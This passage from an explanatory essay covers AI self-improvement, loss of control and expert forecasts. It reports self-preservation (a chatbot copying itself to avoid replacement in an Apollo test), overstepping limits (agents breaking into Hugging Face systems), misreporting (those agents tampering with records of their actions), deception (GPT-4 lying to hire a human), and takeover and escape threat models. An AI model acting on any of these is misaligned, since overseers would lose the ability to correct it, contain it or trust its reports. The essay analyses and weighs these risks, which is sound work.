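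Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and programming. A model produces its own attempts, a program checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. The method suits AI research quite well. An agent can change a training program, measure whether it runs faster, and get a new data point within minutes or hours. In biology, a model may have to wait for cells to grow, and the result may be ambiguous.

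Researchers disagree about how much past progress depended on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study which argued that most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data, so a shortage of data need not stop progress. They also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If Millidge is right, some of the recent gains can't be repeated, because a company can remove the duplicates and junk from its training text only once. The exercises that developers use to train models after the initial training on text are a more promising source of further gains, because AI systems could help design new ones.

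A shortage of data therefore seems unlikely to stop AI from improving at the parts of AI research that a program can score, but it is more likely to hold back its progress on everything else.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

If AI takes over 90 per cent of research tasks and nothing can make up for the rest, research effort can rise tenfold at most. The limit again depends on substitution, this time between tasks. In Tadepalli's model, the central value of σ is 0.61, which means that extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage elsewhere. The ceiling on research effort is then about 370 times the human level, instead of ten, with 90 per cent of tasks automated, and about 134,000 times, instead of a hundred, with 99 per cent automated. These ceilings assume unlimited AI labour, so actual research effort would be lower.

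Tadepalli took the 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy, so it may not describe AI research well. But his conclusion that AI is taking over tasks fast enough for progress to keep accelerating doesn't depend on that figure. With no substitution, his central value for capability falls from 3.45 to about 1.35, still above the threshold of 1. Hard-to-automate tasks were the only obstacle in 7 per cent of his simulation runs, and slow gains in efficiency in 37 per cent.

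This makes a permanent human bottleneck look less likely than the simple tenfold limit suggests, unless the last few per cent of research consists of judgements that time horizons don't measure.

Anthropic already has better data. It has sorted its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI has automated each. As Tadepalli notes, it published only the totals. The individual ratings, repeated over a few years, would show whether the human share of the work is shrinking in every kind of task or staying the same in some.

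### Training runs and the time around the loop

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement needed a new run of that length, AI could improve itself at most four times a year, even if the research between runs took no time.

More efficient training can save time. If efficiency rises sixteenfold, a company can train a model as good as its present one in less than six days instead of 90. It can't also use that whole gain to build a better model, but it might cut the run to about three weeks and use the remaining fourfold gain to make the model more capable. A company can also save time by improving a finished model with further training or better tools instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say that nobody knows how far either can go.

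Ord explains that this generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop, matters so much because a better model can't help with research until someone has finished building it. The usual equations for an intelligence explosion ignore this delay and assume that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one.

Ord's main result is about vertical asymptotes, where a curve rises past every finite level by a particular moment. He proves that when improvements come in separate generations, growth reaches a vertical asymptote only under two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited period, and the gains must add up to an infinite total, so that the level can rise past any limit. Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

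Two imaginary processes both start at a level of 1. The first multiplies its level by ten every month. The second adds only 1 in each generation, but the first generation takes one month and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, infinitely many generations fit into two months.

| Time | Tenfold gain every month | Gain of 1 per generation, each taking half as long |
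|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 2 |
| 1.5 months | 10 | 3 |
| 1.998 months | 10 | 11 |
| 2 months | 100 | No finite level |
| 12 months | 1 trillion | – |

Tenfold gains would transform the world within a year without ever reaching an asymptote. The process with tiny gains reaches one after two months, but it would hardly worry anyone until the last moment. Five seconds before the end, its level is only 21, and the next generation must be completed in two and a half seconds. No real training run or chip factory could work that fast, so an asymptote in a model is a poor guide to how dramatic the real process would be.

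### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations of AI could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this changes so little of the system that the gains would probably run out quickly. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop and use.

A minimum generation time rules out the asymptote but leaves room for growth that is faster than exponential. In the continuous equations that economists normally use, all such growth ends in an asymptote. Under the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², for example, a level that starts at 1 passes every finite value before time 1. If the same gains arrive only once per unit of time, *A* is 2 at time 1, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million at time 5, and it remains finite at every later time.

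Growth of this kind could easily meet Chan's definition of an intelligence explosion. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after a year and about 80 million times after two. At a steady 10 per cent a month, it would roughly triple in the first year.

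A minimum generation time would eventually stop the acceleration, but perhaps not soon enough to matter. Suppose each generation doubles the quality of AI software, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into 30 months. If no generation can take less than a month, the first nine are unaffected, and they improve the software 512-fold in 26 months. After that, quality doubles every month. This is exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year, compared with a rate of fourfold a year at the start. Ord expects something like this sequence, followed by a plateau as AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

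He concludes that anyone trying to detect an explosion can't tell from a few months of measurements whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on what happens later. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop is getting shorter and how close it is to a minimum.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

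An acceleration may also be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, because AI can improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, including $90 million for steps that AI can make more efficient. The first time AI halves the cost of those steps, the total falls to $55 million, making training 1.8 times as efficient. The fifth time, the total falls from $15.6 million to $12.8 million, making training only 1.2 times as efficient as before. The total cannot fall below $10 million unless AI learns to improve the remaining steps.

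Some evidence suggests that AI runs out of easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR gave agents the task of making NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. Human contributors had already put a lot of effort into this, and each further 1 per cent of speed cost roughly $2,500 of human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, spending more on it produced almost no further progress, even though paying people for more work still produced gains.

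The result comes from one small model, and METR rechecked the agents' intermediate solutions for only one run. Better agents might also get further before they stall. Still, the result fits the comparison with apple pickers who can't reach the higher branches, no matter how many pickers there are.

The loop could also keep accelerating but improve only a narrow set of abilities. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes less time than the last and makes AI much better at programming, but adds only half as much to its wider abilities as the previous one. Those wider abilities would never gain more than twice what the first doubling added, however quickly the doublings came.

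Data is the most likely reason for such a split, because AI can check its own work in programming but often can't in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues think that agents may raise benchmark scores while remaining weaker at the breakthroughs that would let a model learn efficiently in a new environment. But they also say that an AI trying only to improve its scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Either would help in fields where data is scarce. Narrow acceleration might therefore lead to broad acceleration, but nothing measured so far shows how long that would take.

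The choice of measure can hide the difference. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes. If the system improves until it never makes a mistake on a certain set of tasks, this number goes to infinity, but its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon could likewise, in principle, become infinite for a system that was still bad at learning or original thought.

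### More chips and more money

The discussion so far applies to a fixed supply of chips, as in a purely software-driven explosion. But better AI can increase computing power by helping to design better chips or earning the money to buy more.

AI already helps with chip design, and a better design for an existing factory could bring gains fairly soon. New factories take years to build, and new manufacturing methods take even longer. Ord estimates that a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could also speed up robotics and so automate chip production, though this would need progress well beyond software.

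Extra revenue can have a faster effect, because a company can spend it on chips that already exist. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a method for adding together the strengths of such feedback loops, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI companies. Progress accelerates if the loops' combined strength is above 1. The economists' generous estimate is that each point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by 9 per cent, whereas acceleration through software alone would require 15 per cent. On that estimate, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute another 0.4.

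Nobody has measured whether better AI brings in enough money to pay for its own expansion. The calculation needs five more quantities, including how much extra income a better model brings in and how much research speeds up with extra computing power. Revenue at AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI computing power about 3.3-fold. This growth doesn't show that AI is paying for its own expansion, because investors still provide most of the money. The wider economy has gained little from AI so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

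If that doesn't change, the size of the economy will eventually limit spending. An industry that spends 1 per cent of national income and triples its spending every year would need 81 per cent after four years, unless the economy was also growing very fast. The loop can continue beyond that point only if AI makes the whole economy much more productive.

Acceleration through chips and revenue would probably be slower than acceleration through software alone, since companies have to raise money, build data centres and connect them to power. It would also be easier to see and to stop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

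## Whether a superintelligent machine would escape human control

An intelligence explosion could produce a superintelligent machine without harming anyone. In Winfield's chain of conditions, it becomes a catastrophe only if the machine also takes resources harmfully and people fail to switch it off. Either of these last two conditions might not be met, because the machine might do only what its owners ask, or people might switch it off once it starts to do damage.

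Serious harm is also possible without superintelligence, or with a machine that obeys every order. Chan and colleagues worry that people with privileged or secret access to the best AI could use it against existing institutions, for example by targeting key decision-makers with persuasion. Coups can also fail because soldiers and officials refuse to take part, but if obedient AI did more of the state's work, anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

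### Machines without a survival instinct

Allan Tucker told Ingham and Mollard that machines lack humans' evolved motive to survive, which he saw as an obstacle to building full AI. Later sceptics used much the same observation as a reason not to fear full AI.

The psychologist Pinker (2015) argued in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", because intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal itself comes from somewhere else. He attributed the urges of despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate, and so concluded that people who expect a clever machine to overthrow its masters are projecting male psychology onto it.

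The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, added evidence from animals in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest can mate. Dominance therefore seems to depend more on competition for mates than on intelligence, and no AI has had to compete for a mate.

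This is a good reply to films in which a computer comes to hate people, but Hawking didn't disagree with it. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces an online question-and-answer session in which readers put the same objection to him. Hawking answered that a designed AI could in principle have any drives or goals, and that people shouldn't assume it would have those of an evolved creature. He thought the real risk was "competence" rather than malice. Someone who builds a hydroelectric dam may have nothing against ants but will still drown any that live in the valley.

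### Survival as a means to an end

Hawking took his argument from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that an AI with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help them reach whatever goal they have.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. This is close to Pinker's claim that goals come from outside intelligence, but Pinker concludes that an intelligent machine need not want power, while Bostrom concludes that it need not want anything people value.

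The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

- staying in existence
- keeping one's present final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns without any urge to, because otherwise they would get into trouble that interfered with their other plans. A machine could avoid being switched off for the same kind of reason.

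The second item on the list matters as much for human control as the first. A machine that aims to calculate pi will calculate less of it if engineers give it a different aim, so it has a reason to stop them. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving its goal may be more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself has little need to protect any particular copy, as long as the others pursue the same goal.

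Russell, Hawking's co-author in May 2014, illustrated the point with a robot that fetches coffee. LeCun and Zador argued with him about it in public in 2019, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. In Russell's model, the robot's only reward comes from delivering the coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables the human first. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the human switches it off, the robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time without the button and 100 per cent with it. It therefore presses the button, however small the risk, even though nobody has programmed it to hate people or fear death.

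Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous, because they may retaliate or have robots that protect them. This changes the calculation, as the table shows for two levels of danger.

| The robot's choice | Success if people stop 5% of attacks | Success if people stop 0.1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 99% | 99% |
| Disables the human first | 95% | 99.9% |

A robot whose goal never changes does better by leaving the human alone while it is weak, and by attacking once it is strong enough to get away with nearly every attack. So Zador's objection is sound for weak machines but fails for the superintelligent ones in the argument. Bostrom similarly argued that an agent that cooperates because it benefits from cooperating may turn on people when its situation changes. Its good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of what it would do later.

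LeCun proposed putting safeguards into the robot's objective instead. He argued that if the penalty for harming a person were a hundred times the reward for the coffee, the robot would never press the button. He compared leaving out such terms to building a car without brakes. But Zador had mentioned that a sufficiently powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around its own off switch, and Russell replied that this was one of the things he wanted to prevent. The forcefield would harm nobody, so the designers would have to anticipate it and penalise it separately.

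LeCun also pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a competent company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The episode also supports LeCun, because the company noticed and changed the objective. People can correct such mistakes as long as the system can't stop them, so it matters a great deal whether a machine would protect its goals.

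### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that a superintelligent machine would resist people and take what they need depends on five premises:

1. The machine chooses its actions for their effect on some goal.
2. The goal extends far enough into the future for a shutdown to get in its way.
3. The goal leaves out things that people need, and nothing else in the design makes up for the omission.
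4. The machine understands that people could stop it.
5. Resisting them gives it a better chance of success than cooperating.

Some critics deny that a computer could have goals of its own. Raza (2015), in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that anything short of a fully Darwinian process could provide them. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo takes a related view. He thinks a machine would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and fail without constant upkeep. Survival would then be its main concern rather than a means to another goal. He may be right about what it takes to care, but the argument that a machine would escape control doesn't require it to care. A chess program has no feelings about its king, but defends it because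 losing the king loses the game.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects in the same article that intelligent agents don't behave like Russell's robot. A person who goes to get someone a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. This is true, but people have many other concerns that outweigh the coffee. Her example shows that an intelligent agent can have a sense of proportion, but not that designers can reliably give one to a superintelligent machine. Whether they can is one of the two questions on which Carlsmith and Soares differed most.

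LeCun questioned the premise about time, saying that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to survive and anyone can turn it off. Bostrom's counterexample is a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips and might then go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count. But he admits that this happens only if the extra checks have no downside for it and it has nothing better to do, so even a small penalty for using resources would stop it. LeCun's point is therefore strong for short tasks but weaker for the long projects that AI companies now want their systems to run, because a shutdown halfway through would leave the work unfinished.

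Bostrom himself qualified the argument about resources, writing that the case for unlimited expansion is clearest for a superintelligence with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. Expansion may not be worth the effort for a machine that faces equals or can't expand easily. He also wrote that nobody fully understood how competition between such machines would change their incentives.

The argument also allows for prevention, because Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Russell proposed counteracting them by making machines uncertain about what people want, so that they leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear to them. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who moderated much of the 2019 exchange, concluded that the issue was whether people could make machines' values match their own, which he thought possible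 but not certain. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, and that Russell would not, because the remaining 0.1 per cent was a risk to everyone's existence.

### What today's systems have done

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of Chan's co-authors, told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that it was about to be replaced. He concluded that it really didn't want people to shut it down. Quanta Magazine compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. The testers had told the chatbot that it should promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They then let it find an email saying that the company no longer wanted that goal and was therefore replacing the chatbot. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy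 itself.

The transcripts undermine the claim that chatbots want to survive as people do. They do less to undermine the instrumental argument, which concerns what a machine does once someone has given it a goal. Hinton fell back on that argument when the magazine questioned him. The chatbot treated its survival as a means to its assigned goal, but it was following instructions that few users would give, and it had been told the method. The test shows that a model can follow this reasoning when people lay it out, but it is little evidence of how often a model would do so unprompted.

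In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents went beyond the tests the company had set them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The intrusion shows that AI agents can do unauthorised damage without any instinct to survive. It doesn't show that they had a lasting aim of their own or sought power in general, and they were far from superintelligent. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own agents were responsible, but it then moved to contain them.

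### Pulling the plug

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, responded to Musk and Hawking by asking whether people wouldn't notice this happening and turn the computers off. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer's 2017 column in Scientific American, quotes him with approval and mentions that Google's DeepMind had developed the idea of a "big red button" for doing so. Schmidt's answer assumes that people would notice the danger, agree to act, and still be able to.

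Shermer and Pinker both expected people to notice any danger because AI was developing slowly, which gave engineers time to test each version and add safeguards. This is a sensible reason to doubt that an explosion will catch anyone unprepared, as long as progress stays slow. But it is little help in judging whether a superintelligent machine would escape human control after an explosion has fitted years of progress into months.

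Automating AI research may also make problems harder to see. Chan's group points out that people who take less part in the research could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in it. They add that recent AI systems have been harder to oversee than earlier ones, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee AI. A machine that understood what would get it switched off would have a reason to behave well during tests, so the more capable the machine, the less reassuring a clean test result would be.

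People who notice a problem may still disagree about what to do. Switching off a system that runs a company's main product, or a country's defences, would do serious, immediate harm, while people may disagree about how dangerous the system is. Russell exaggerated when he said in the debate that nobody could switch off Facebook's platform because it belonged to a corporation built to make a profit. A government could order a shutdown, but governments take time. Shermer's column quotes Yudkowsky's calculation that a mind a million times as fast as a human brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Even at a thousand times human speed, a machine could do about 19 years' thinking while a committee deliberated for a week.

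The button works only if people know where the machine is. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain, or secretly corrupt the successors they help to build. If a system had copied itself to 50 places and investigators had a 98 per cent chance of finding each copy, their chance of finding all of them would be only 36 per cent.

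LeCun replied that even the most intelligent machine has a physical body with needs, which makes it vulnerable. At present this is a serious obstacle to escape, because a leading AI model runs on expensive specialised chips that use a lot of electricity, and there are few places to hide them. But a software-driven explosion would erode this protection, since its main effect would be to reduce the number of chips needed for the same ability.

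If people can't switch a hostile machine off, other machines might defeat it. LeCun argued that a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue one would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. In the World Economic Forum's *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*, the psychologist Tony Prescott argued for relying on people and loyal AI together. Both arguments assume that the defenders are reliable. Bengio read Russell's objections as a worry that defensive robots could have faulty goals too, and would already be armed.

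The defenders also have to be nearly as capable as the attacker, which is quite likely if several companies advance together. During an intelligence explosion, however, a short lead could become a large one. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The best defensive AI might then belong to the company that had lost control.

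### From intelligence to power

A machine could seek resources and avoid being switched off, yet still be unable to do much. In the May 2014 article, which Giant Freakin Robot's *Stephen Hawking Warns Against Artificial Intelligence* quotes, Hawking and his co-authors imagined AI "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" and developing incomprehensible weapons. These are all ways to turn intelligence into power, but none is automatic, because markets have rules, inventions need testing, leaders ignore advice, and someone has to build the weapons.

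The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy and society over decades, however quickly the technology improves, because people and organisations need time to change how they work. Chan's group partly agree, writing that even AI superior to humans in general might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

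The delays protect people better from some dangers than from others. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus then spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. In such cases the delays hold back defence more than attack. Computer security is different, because attack and defence could both move at the speed of software.

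A machine without hands can also get people to act for it. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a human to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, and told him it had poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine found that researchers had told the system to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and dealt with the website on its behalf. The story is therefore poor evidence that an AI would devise such a plan on its own. But the worker did the job, which suggests that lacking a body is less of a handicap for a system that has money and can write.

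Institutions may also hand over power before a machine tries to take it. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is normal for hospitals, courts and factories, but AI companies handed most of their coding to AI in under two years. An army that feared a rival might move just as quickly. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while none of them can vastly outthink and outperform the others. They also argue that some forces would preserve those checks, such as the spread of AI to many owners and advances that favour defence.

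The slow pace of real-world change is therefore a better argument against a takeover within weeks than against a loss of control over decades. It might not even prevent a sudden war. Chan's group warn that if one state appeared close to a decisive lead, its rivals might threaten or attack it first because of what they expected AI to do, whether or not AI could actually do it.

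## What probabilities experts have given since 2014

Pollsters have asked AI researchers for their best guesses because nobody has measured how likely an intelligence explosion is, or how likely people would be to keep control of what it produced. Some pollsters asked about human-level AI, and others about faster progress, superintelligence or extinction. People often quote an answer about one of these as if it were about another.

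### The poll for Bostrom's book

Bostrom wanted figures for *Superintelligence*, so he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports 170 replies from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

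They asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. The average answer for a 50 per cent chance was much later, 2081, because some people named very distant years.

Respondents next assumed that such a machine existed and estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for thirty. The AGI conference participants gave 15 and 90 per cent, and the most-cited authors gave 5 and 50. The question did not mention acceleration, but the two-year answer comes close to a forecast of an explosion, and every group thought such a rapid advance unlikely.

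On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that human-level machines would lead to an existential catastrophe. The average was 24 per cent among the AGI participants and 8 per cent among the most-cited authors.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and asked them directly about an intelligence explosion. Its 2023 survey got 2,778 responses. It gave each participant one of three questions about an explosion, and roughly 300 people answered each question.

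AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording of the question. Participants rated how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in less than five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast. The 2016 figures in the table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

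| Probability that the argument is broadly correct | Respondents in 2016 | Respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

The answers hardly changed in seven years, although ChatGPT was released in between. In both years, 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument was clearly more likely right than wrong, and about half thought it was unlikely to be right.

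Unlike Chan's definition, the question covers technology in general, so someone who expects AI itself to improve explosively while factories and clinical trials hold everything else back should rate the argument as unlikely. The question is also conditional on AI doing nearly all the research, and a respondent who doubts it ever will might not know whether to count that doubt against the argument.

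For the other two questions, respondents assumed that human-level AI existed. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that the rate of technological improvement would rise dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within thirty. The median chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty.

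A tenfold rise over thirty years requires the pace of progress to grow by only 8 per cent a year, while a tenfold rise over two years requires it to more than triple each year. The 80 per cent estimate for thirty years is therefore not a forecast of an intelligence explosion in the modern sense, though the 20 per cent estimate for two years is much closer to one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but took the possibility seriously.

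Participants also estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and less research effort or less progress in algorithms the least. This fits badly with a software-driven explosion, which would have to happen without more chips. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some participants misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have stopped progress entirely.

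Respondents' estimates of when human-level AI would arrive changed much more. AI Impacts defines human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the samples. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the latest result.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Years away |
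|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts carried out the last of these surveys in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, so the answers predate most of the automation of programming at AI companies. The median respondent put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

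### Interviews inside and outside the AI companies

Surveys like these record numbers without the reasons for them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers for their reasons but not for probabilities. They interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

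Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so some people must have both considered the risk urgent and raised such doubts. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

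Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided and more sceptical about explosive growth, and several expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

The participants offered several explanations for this split. A researcher who had left one of the companies said that people there had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out false. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

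Field and colleagues interviewed only seven company researchers and nine academics, so the split between the two groups is suggestive at best. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who never think about the subject were therefore unlikely to be interviewed. But the study shows that experts can disagree about an explosion because they work in different places and see different evidence.

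### Forecasts made in 2026

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, published the best-known individual forecast of the year. In *Automating AI Research*, he puts the chance that a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement at 30 per cent by the end of 2027 and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028. On those figures, if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance that it happens in 2028 is 30 out of 70, or about 43 per cent.

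Clark's probability is for the full automation of AI research, not for an intelligence explosion. He argues that most AI progress comes from patient engineering rather than brilliant ideas, so even an uncreative AI could build its successors, though progress would be slower. If full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental weakness that people must find a way around.

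The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly publishes forecasts of an earlier milestone, an "automated coder" that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, whose title says that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". The group had described such an explosion in its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI starts 2027 doing research under human direction and by the end of the year is improving itself far beyond human abilities. But a scenario isn't necessarily its writers' median forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mentions that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, at one point put his median date for AGI at around 2031.

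The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a standing panel of experts on AI. One of the panel's questions, discussed under the post, caused confusion because it asked what other panellists would say. On average, the experts expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose the "rapid" progress scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The figure would be the same if every expert was certain that progress would be slower but expected 23 per cent of colleagues to judge it wrongly. The institute corrected its report after a reader complained.

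In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 26 per cent said that recursive self-improvement already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, and 35 per cent thought it would take between three and 25 years. Cybernews defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human intervention. The researchers disagreed about whether this already existed, probably because they had different ideas of how much help, and how little intervention, was enough.

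Some company leaders go further. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk as saying much the same. Axios adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. Altman and Musk may be using "singularity" to mean a period of rapid change that has begun, whereas Vinge used it to mean intelligence beyond the human level.

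### The same number for different events

A probability of 10 per cent recurs in these forecasts. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the same figure from more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, but for much smaller disasters.

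| Source | Event given a 10 per cent chance | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Machines greatly surpass every human in most professions | Within 2 years of human-level AI |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | By 2027 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power | No limit |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
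| MIT AI Risk Initiative | AI causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without further safeguards | Within 5 years |

Hinton is much more pessimistic than the median researcher in the 2024 survey, even though both gave the same number. His covers only extinction within ten years, whereas the survey's has no time limit and includes a permanent loss of human power. The MIT figure is almost no evidence about an intelligence explosion, because a cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without any superintelligence.

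Forecasts that seem contradictory can also be compatible. AI might master AI research long before all other work, so someone could agree both with Clark that AI will probably be able to train its own successors by the end of 2028 and with the 2024 survey that human-level AI has only an even chance of existing by 2042. But they would have to believe that automating AI research would not quickly lead to automating other work, so they probably would not expect a broad intelligence explosion.

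### Predictions that came too early and too late

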